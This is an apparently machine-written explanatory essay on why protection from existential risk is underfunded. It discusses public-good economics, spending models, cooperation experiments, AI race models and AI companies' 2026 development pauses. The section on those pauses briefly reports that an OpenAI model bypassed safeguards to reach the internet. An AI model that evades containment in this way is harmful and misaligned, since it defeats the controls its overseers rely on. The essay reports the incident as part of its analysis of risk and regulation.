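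In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives reasons for keeping a broader definition. A definition limited to extinction leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery, and people who doubt that extinction would be bad may still want a word for those outcomes. Greaves isn't convinced that a value-free definition would be better, but suggests that researchers could use the broad concept to choose which events matter and then study those events in more neutral terms. In practice, this is close to the separation Cremer and Kemp want.

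Similar priorities can follow from more ordinary values. Suppose someone wants 8 billion unmodified humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, with lives of 80 years, and gives each future person 1 per cent of the weight of a living one. The future would contain 10 trillion people, who would together count for 12 times as much as everyone alive today. That would make preventing extinction a very high priority, but it would not justify sacrificing billions of living people for a tiny reduction in risk.

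Cremer and Kemp's second criticism is that researchers study one threat at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also consider how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. For example, governments might one day cool the climate by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Judged alone, that might not look like a global catastrophe, but if a war or a solar storm stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures would rise quickly while people were struggling to recover. A list of separate probabilities would leave out this danger. But a model that included every such interaction would need many more inputs, most of them guesses.

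Cremer and Kemp's third worry is that fear of extinction could justify dangerous emergency powers. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and other differences between governments may explain it.

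Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the possibility that some future invention will let small groups destroy civilisation. Bostrom described a system of constant surveillance, with everyone wearing a device that has cameras and microphones. He suggested that civilisation might need this system to survive if such an invention were possible, but they fear that an aspiring autocrat would ignore that condition.

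They would rather governments banned or delayed dangerous technologies, and they cite the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification as a success. They also want citizens' assemblies to judge the field's recommendations, partly because research suggests that diverse groups can solve problems better than uniform groups of more able people.

A commenter on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's post about the paper, objected that the paper often asserted its case without arguing for it. In particular, the commenter said, it dismissed the strategy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones without presenting the arguments for that strategy. The commenter also noted that the paper never discusses how hard it would be to include future generations in a democratic process. An assembly could show which risks living people are willing to take, but most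 of the people who would lose from an existential catastrophe could not take part.

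## Why protection from existential risk is an undersupplied public good

A government could accept an estimate of existential risk and agree on a rule for acting on it, but still decline to pay for protection. Most of the benefit would go to people who don't pay its taxes, because they live in other countries or haven't been born yet.

### Two properties of a public good

A public good is non-excludable, meaning no one can keep others from enjoying it, and non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A lighthouse is the usual example, because a captain who has paid nothing can still steer by its light without dimming it for other ships.

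A lower chance of extinction is both non-excludable and non-rival. If one country deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, it can't exclude the countries that refused to contribute from that protection, and protecting one person doesn't leave less protection for anyone else.

The things people buy to produce this safety are often private goods. Only one person can use a dose of vaccine, and the owner of a bunker can lock the door. But if the people inside a bunker could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe, that prospect would be a public good, even for people without a place in it who want humanity to continue.

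A company can't make much money from a public good because people who don't pay get it anyway. Within a country, the government can solve this by taxing everyone who benefits, but no government can tax the whole world.

### The shortfall between countries

Write $M$ for the world's total spending on some form of protection, and $B_i(M)$ for what that protection is worth to country $i$. The marginal benefit $B_i'(M)$ is what the country gains from one more dollar of spending. If a country considers only its own citizens, it stops paying when that gain falls to a dollar:

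$$B_i'(M) = 1$$

For the world as a whole, spending should continue until the last dollar brings a dollar of benefit to all countries together:

$$\sum_j B_j'(M) = 1$$

As long as each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, a country stops spending well before the point that would be best for the world. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, describes this gap as the core reason for underinvestment in survival in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury.

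Suppose that when total spending on protection is $M$ billion dollars, one more dollar is worth $1000/M$ dollars to the world. The world should then spend $1,000 billion, the point at which an extra dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit. A country that receives 25 per cent of the benefit would stop at $250 billion, and one that receives 4 per cent would stop at $40 billion. Once the larger country has spent its $250 billion, an extra dollar from the smaller one would bring it only 16 cents of benefit, so it pays nothing. The smaller country is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, and total spending is a quarter of what it should be.

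Countries often have to decide whether to fund a single project. Suppose a programme costs $100 billion and is worth $1,000 billion to the world. A country that receives 4 per cent of the benefit would gain $40 billion, so it would not pay $100 billion for the programme. If the world consisted of 25 such countries acting separately, none would fund it, even though it is worth ten times its cost. But a country that receives 25 per cent of the benefit would gain $250 billion, so it would fund the programme by itself.

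A commenter on the LessWrong post *x risks are a tragedies of the commons* noted that existential risk differs from most tragedies of the commons. A fisherman who limits his catch while everyone else overfishes usually ends up worse off, but someone who pays alone to prevent extinction can still gain far more than they spend.

A large country may still hold out if another one might pay. Suppose that two countries each have 25 per cent of the benefit. Each would be $150 billion better off if it paid for the programme, but $250 billion better off if the other one did, so both may wait. If the programme cost $300 billion, neither would pay for it alone, though they would both gain by splitting the bill. (Some kinds of protection need every country to take part, and then even a generous large country can't provide them alone.)

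### People who cannot pay

A world government could close the gap between countries by taxing everyone, but Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that even this would not account for most of the benefit. The people who would live in the future if humanity survived have the most at stake. He thought they would gladly pay enormous sums for a little more protection, but they have no way to do so. As Leigh puts it, they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue.

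Suppose a programme costs $3,000 billion and is worth $1,000 billion in total to people now alive. A world government that served only living people would reject it. If the programme were worth another $9,000 billion to future people, they could cover the missing $2,000 billion and still gain, but they have no way to pay people alive today. Governments can shift some costs to the next few generations by borrowing, but no lender will wait ten thousand years for repayment.

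This second gap could be much larger than the first. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least $10^{16}$ people could live on it. The 8 billion alive today are less than a millionth of that number.

Unlike the gap between countries, the gap across time exists only if people not yet born count morally. Leigh says this explicitly and relies on a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, what matters is total well-being, so extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but never being born harms nobody, so a world government that held this view would see no gap across time.

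Giving future people even a small weight leaves a large gap if humanity would otherwise last a long time, though discounting can shrink it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. Leigh points out that, by the same arithmetic, Christopher Columbus would count for more than everyone now alive.

### Whether national self-interest already calls for more

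These two gaps alone would still leave each country spending at least as much on reducing existential risk as its own living citizens' interests justify. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States spends far less than that, which suggests that the gaps don't fully explain the neglect.

Cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for 330 million people saves 330,000 lives on average. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so this reduction is worth about $3.3 trillion.

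Shulman and Thornley use more cautious figures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and ask how much it would be worth to Americans to reduce the chance of one in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe | At least 5 in 9 |
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
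| Value at $7 million a life, the lowest official figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of this that goes to Americans already alive | $517 billion |

They estimate that a suitable programme would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It would include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Their itemised costs total about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats.

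The calculation leaves out people in other countries, and the programme would be worth its cost even if future generations were ignored, so neither public-good gap can explain why a government would reject it. The first gap applies to a more expensive programme. If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, it would not be worthwhile for the United States alone, but it would be for a group of countries that shared the cost.

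The least certain input is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they don't derive either figure from the separate measures.

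On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. They put the total risk at about 1.85 per cent a decade, based largely on Ord's estimates, so the programme would have to remove about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove a third of it.

Their argument about ordinary pandemics is more secure because it doesn't depend on such estimates. One study put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological part of their programme would cost. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, so the programme would have to prevent one in five of them to achieve that reduction. Whether it would is open to doubt,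 but planners make the same kind of estimate for floods.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the gap between the benefits to present and future generations makes less practical difference than its size suggests. They think a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight, because both would fund many of the same projects first and further projects would achieve less.

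For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever was adopted second would remove only a quarter of a point. These numbers are only an illustration, so the claim that the two policies would end up close together remains a judgement.

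They make an exception for refuges, which would save few people now alive but might allow humanity to recover. Living people's concern for the future could still justify some spending on refuges. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for this purpose, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

### Jones's estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches much larger figures for a single risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. The amount worth spending then depends on how much of the risk the spending can remove.

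In Jones's model, a representative person has income $y$ during a period of ten years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. She spends $x$ on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, so as to maximise

$$u(y-x) + [1-\delta(x)]\,\beta V$$

Here $u$ is the benefit she gets from consumption, $V$ is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and $\beta$ discounts it to the present. The chance of extinction is

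$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

The risk without any spending is $\delta_0$, the share of it that spending could ever remove is $\phi$, and $\alpha$ measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, $\delta_0$ is 1 per cent and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline also assumes that the remaining life of an average American is worth 180 years of consumption, and it gives no weight to future generations.

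With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
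| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, again giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. Spending at least 1 per cent was justified in 65 per cent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33 per cent. These results depend on the ranges that Jones chose, such as an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent, so the 65 per cent figure isn't the probability that the world should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP.

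The runs with no spending combine a low risk with ineffective measures. Spending nothing is best if the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the baseline values, it buys about $4.20 worth. That return is proportional to the initial risk, $\delta_0$, so it falls below a dollar when that risk is less than about 0.24 per cent for the decade.

The two groups of forecasters in the 2022 tournament were on opposite sides of this line. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly, this is about 0.05 per cent a decade, which is too low to justify any spending in Jones's model. The experts' 3 per cent comes to about 0.4 per cent a decade, which would justify spending more than 5 per cent of GDP. (Both forecasts presumably assumed some precautions, so the risk without any would be higher.) Even though the model gives no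 weight to the distant future, its results still depend on the size of the risk, which is disputed.

Jones's model also leaves out free riding. The representative person gets the full benefit of her own spending, as though everyone in the world spent the same share at once. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest heavily but points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. She suggests extending the model to national governments.

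In a rough version of that extension, how much a country should spend depends heavily on whose GDP "a year's GDP" means in Jones's assumptions. If it means the whole world's, a country with a quarter of the world economy would buy only a quarter as much safety with each percentage point of its own GDP. If that country acted alone, its return on the first dollar would fall from $4.20 to about $1.06, and its best spending from 15.8 per cent of GDP to about 1.5 per cent. A country with a fifth of the world economy would spend nothing. But if a year of American GDP could remove half of the removable risk, the United States should spend the full 15.8 per cent by itself. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how much such spending reduces the risk.

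Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for everyone. They find that even with the lowest risk estimate among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid existential risk. They conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". But they compare a risky future with one in which this payment guarantees a good outcome, so their estimate measures what safety would be worth if it could be bought.

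Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this difficulty about Jones's paper in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Lashkari noted that the costs of responding to COVID-19 were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would consist of. Most of the proposals on one prominent list would also affect how AI develops, so they are hard to separate from the decision about how fast to build it.

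### What else could explain the neglect

Free riding between countries can explain why nobody funds a programme that is too expensive for any one of them, but not why a large country neglects pandemic defences that would pay for themselves at home. Some of the explanation must lie within countries.

Protection is undersupplied partly because the same problem arises on a smaller scale, among the citizens of a single country. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost each American about $1,200 over the decade and bring each of them a benefit worth about $2,000. Nobody would pay $1,200 alone, since almost all of the benefit would go to other people. A tax would solve this, but someone first has to persuade the government to impose it. A person who spends years campaigning for a safer world bears most of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit.

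Politicians have little reason to take up existential risk on their own. Leigh observes that successful prevention is hard to present to voters as an achievement because nothing happens, while responding to a crisis is highly visible. Voters have little reason to study the subject either, because one vote hardly affects a global danger. Companies and governments gain from more powerful technology, but many of the benefits of safeguards go to their rivals.

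Leigh's example is the outbreaks before COVID-19. Despite warnings from SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. This is good evidence that governments neglect prevention even when there are precedents and much of the harm would fall on their own citizens. It is weaker evidence about existential risks, which governments may neglect for additional reasons.

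The American government routinely uses cost-benefit analysis, but mainly to check regulations that an agency has proposed. No one has to calculate what a programme against a catastrophe would be worth unless someone proposes it. People may also find it hard to grasp the probability and scale of such events, which would weaken demand for protection even where the incentives were sound.

Some of the low spending may be reasonable. A government that shares the superforecasters' view of AI, or doubts that anyone knows how to reduce the risk, isn't neglecting its citizens by Jones's standard.

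### What spending figures can prove

Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, roughly 0.01 per cent of its GDP, and that much of this was ill-suited to the most extreme threats. They found no large increase after COVID-19. One pandemic bill in 2022 included only about $2 billion of new spending, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion from a larger package before passing it. Ord recommended raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty, to $80 million a year, less than 3 per cent of what the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019.

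Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 on reducing existential risk from AI, and Shulman and Thornley put later spending at under $100 million a year. By comparison, Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on preventing and limiting climate change.

These sums are small, but such totals are weak evidence of underspending because they depend on what people count. A company that makes its AI system easier to control may record the cost as ordinary product development. A biosecurity budget may go mostly to dangers that could never threaten humanity as a whole. The AI estimate for 2020 also predates ChatGPT.

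Budgets also omit protection other than spending. Leigh notes that a society can lower the risk either by building up its defences or by holding back dangerous technology. If a government delays a risky line of research, society loses the benefit of that research, but no safety budget includes the loss. During the pandemic, the United States "spent" about 4 per cent of GDP on protection in Jones's sense, mostly through lost economic activity.

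The main weakness is that total spending does not show what the next dollar would achieve. Spending can be low because people neglect a danger, because the remedy is cheap, or because nobody has found a remedy. Analysts who agree that spending is too low can still differ enormously about how much is needed. Shulman and Thornley's programme sets aside up to $10 billion for AI over ten years, or $1 billion a year. Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was justified in most of the cases he considered, which for the United States would be about $280 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley started from the cost of particular measures, while Jones assumed a rate at which money reduces risk. If the useful projects ran out after the first $1 billion, spending the other $279 billion would not be justified.

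## How the incentive problem differs from one risk to another

Some kinds of protection need only one willing country, while others fail if a single country refuses. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods along these lines in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The table applies four of his categories to large risks.

| Type | Example | Who has reason to act | How provision fails |
|---|---|---|---|
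| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Any capable country that would gain more than it pays | Each capable country waits for another |
| Weakest link | Keeping dangerous pathogens inside laboratories | Every country, provided the others are careful too | One country can't or won't meet the standard |
| Aggregate effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Each country, but only up to its own share of the benefit | Everyone does too little |
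| Mutual restraint | Not building a dangerous weapon or technology | Countries that trust the others to hold back | One country goes ahead, perhaps in secret |

Barrett's remaining category is coordination on a common standard, such as international time. Free riding is not a problem there, because a country gains nothing by departing from a standard that everyone else uses.

Free riding is mildest for asteroids. Suppose that $n$ countries could each deflect one at cost $C$, that each would gain $B$, and that they decide separately. A country that acts gets $B-C$ for certain. One that waits gets $B$, unless all the others wait too. Neither choice is better when the chance that all the others wait is $C/B$, and if every country waits with the same probability, the chance that nobody acts is

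$$\left(\frac{C}{B}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the cost of acting is 40 per cent of the benefit, the chance that no country acts is 16 per cent with two capable countries and 32 per cent with five, so a rescue is less likely when more countries could carry it out. But if the cost is only 1 per cent of the benefit, the chance that two countries both fail to act is 1 in 10,000. For an asteroid that would kill everyone, the cost would be far less than 1 per cent of the benefit, and governments could also talk to each other.

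Laboratory safety is only roughly a weakest-link good, since every laboratory adds some risk. Suppose that 49 laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a pandemic pathogen in a year and a fiftieth has a 1 in 100 chance, so that the total risk is about 1.5 per cent. If the 49 careful laboratories halved their risk, the total would fall only to 1.2 per cent. If the careless one instead matched the others' original risk, the total would fall to 0.5 per cent. A country that has paid for good containment therefore gains more by helping a careless neighbour than by improving its own laboratories. Eradicating a disease is similar. Polio, an example in Barrett's talk for the Carnegie Council, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), can spread again from the last country that harbours it.

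Mutual restraint over a new weapon also requires every country to take part, but a country may gain far more by breaking it than a laboratory gains by being careless. The laboratory saves a little money, whereas the only country with the weapon may gain power over all the others. The more countries hold back, the more the last one may gain by building the weapon.

### Three experiments with small groups

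Researchers have studied aggregate efforts by having groups of people play games for money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total reached €120, its members kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

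Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and the other five narrowly missed it. One group in ten succeeded at 50 per cent and none did at 10 per cent. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep €4 on average at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. The failures at 10 per cent are therefore weak evidence of free riding, because those groups were better off taking the risk. Half of the groups failed at 90 per cent even though paying was clearly in everyone's interest.

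Milinski's players knew exactly how much money would keep them safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play in 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Players first announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, but neither was binding.

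| What players knew beforehand | Average pledge | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

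Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they didn't know it, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged.

The prices explain why. If nine players have each bought 15 chips and the threshold is 150, the tenth can save about €1 by buying 14, but the group then misses the threshold and she loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Including the €0.05 bonus, each chip is worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to the group, but the buyer pays €1 for it. Each player would have received €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, and €16 if nobody had bought any.

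By the same arithmetic, buying enough chips to be safe is in each player's own interest only if the group knows the threshold to within about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line and found that cooperation held when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that, in theory, a treaty to avoid crossing a known threshold needs no penalties if crossing it would be terrible enough, because the prospect of catastrophe would deter cheating. Existential risks rarely have a known threshold. Nobody knows how many burning cities would cause a nuclear winter that kills everyone, or how capable an AI system must be before people can't control it.

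In both of these games, the same people paid and benefited. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) used a game in which one group's restraint benefited only later groups. Five players, recruited online, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

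When each person decided alone, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that continued were still full for the second group, and none was full for the fourth. Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take, and everyone took the median amount. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

Voting works partly because it reduces the number of people who have to be considerate. Suppose considerate players take 10 units and the others take 20. Without a vote, all five must be considerate, which has a 15 per cent chance if 68 per cent of people are. With a vote, three are enough, and the chance rises to 81 per cent. Voting also reassured people that others wouldn't exploit them, and the share of considerate players rose to 88 per cent, which brings the chance to 99 per cent.

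When the vote bound only three of the five players, most of the benefit disappeared. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5 per cent under the partial vote. Hauser and colleagues compared the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which bound only some countries.

### From students to states

Experiments like these are better for comparing rules than for predicting what governments will do. The groups in Magdeburg differed only in what they knew, so it is reasonable to attribute the collapse to the uncertain threshold. But the share of groups that succeeded is no guide to the share of treaties that will. The players had equal wealth, decided quickly and stood to lose a few euros. Governments deal with the same rivals for decades and can reward or punish them through trade, which should make cooperation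 easier. They also differ in wealth and answer to voters and industries, which may make it harder.

In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski brought a later climate game closer to real negotiations by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Barrett and Dannenberg noted a parallel between their own game and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments set a limit of 2°C of warming and then pledged cuts too small to meet it. Their players did the same when the threshold was uncertain, but ordinary free riding would lead to the same result.

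Hauser's result is the hardest to transfer, because no body can impose a majority decision on every government. The vote also depended on most players being willing to make a sacrifice. When the group could safely take only 40 units, a pool's chance of surviving fell by about 15 percentage points. Protecting future generations could mean giving up far more than a few units in a game.

### Races

A developer in a race may cut safety even if it cares about safety and would itself suffer from a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values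 its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing. But the team also adds $\epsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

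$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

(If this gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.) If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be safe only in proportion to its lead. With a lead of $\Delta$ over the second team, it chooses $s = \Delta/e$. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when $\mu$ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
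|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. If $\mu$ were 2, so that skill mattered more than cutting corners, two teams without information would choose complete safety even at the highest enmity. The model also assumes a single winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Its most useful result is that merging teams or reducing hostility can lower the danger even if no one becomes more cautious by nature.

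### The AI companies' pauses in 2026

A real AI company's caution can also depend on how far ahead it is. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Several companies slowed down later that year anyway. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though the companies had no formal agreement. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. The company said the pause set it back against competitors, Business Standard reported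 in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He called this a precaution, not a response to any incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

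Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic therefore accepted a delay without a large lead, which goes beyond what its February policy seems to require. But six weeks is short, and UA.News noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that smaller-scale research continued. The episode is good evidence that a company will accept some delay without an agreement, but not that it would accept one long enough to make it fall behind its competitors.

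Both companies now want rules that apply to all AI companies. Amodei argued that only a law could ensure all companies comply, and OpenAI called for common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. The race model predicts this, since each team would take more care if it knew the others would too. Self-interest would also explain it. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of the same article, cites critics who accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors, and an editor who thinks a slowdown would save the laboratories money.

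### When the most optimistic actor decides

Even actors who want only the common good can cause a disaster if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

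In their model, an initiative has a true value $V$, and each of $N$ actors estimates it with an independent random error. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. Write $F$ for the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that $F(-V)$ is the chance that one actor correctly rejects a harmful initiative. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$1 - F(-V)^N$$

Suppose $V$ is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor has a 16 per cent chance of making the mistake. With five actors, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent, even though none of them is selfish or careless. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance would fall to 3 per cent.

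Actors who can't consult each other can require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before they act. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four actors should each wait for an estimate above 1. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead with the harmful initiative from 58 to 11 per cent.

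It matters that the governments' errors are independent. If all twenty relied on the same climate model, they would tend to make the same mistake, and adding more governments would change little. A critical post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. That objection is fair for most decisions, since societies can often learn from a dissenter's mistake, but it is weaker for a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe.

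### Remedies and their limits

Cost sharing suits "single best effort" problems, which one country can solve for everyone. Countries that can't deflect an asteroid could help to pay one that can. That would give it less reason to wait for a rival to do it. But if everyone expects the capable country to act anyway, its threat not to act is hard to believe, and the others have little reason to pay.

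The usual proposal for weakest-link problems is to set a minimum standard and fund the countries that can't afford to meet it. Funding doesn't help when a government refuses inspections, and negotiators may have to lower the standard to what the least willing country will accept to get every country to agree.

Aggregate efforts need a way to make joining worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg give two successful examples. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, so staying out cost them more than it saved. MARPOL, a treaty against pollution from ships, set technical standards for oil tankers that became more attractive as more countries adopted them. Both methods depend on enough countries taking part, and Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that climate change is a more complex problem.

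Mutual restraint needs treaties that countries can verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a small laboratory or a computer program is much easier to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. Requiring unanimity creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because a single country that underestimates a good treaty's value can block it. If the treaty's true value is +1 and there are five countries with the same errors as before, there is again a 58 per cent chance that at least one refuses.

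Companies in a race could agree to slow down together, but competition law may treat such an agreement as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei's proposed law would avoid this legal problem by requiring audits, placing independent assessors inside companies and limiting how fast AI systems may improve their successors. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, who he estimates are at most a year behind.

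Amodei would also keep companies liable for the damage they cause. Liability makes a developer count harm to other people as a cost of its own, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to pay $2 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would spare society fifty times that amount in expected harm. Compulsory insurance could raise the limit, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and liability could not be enforced after extinction.

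## General biases in judging risk and how far they carry over

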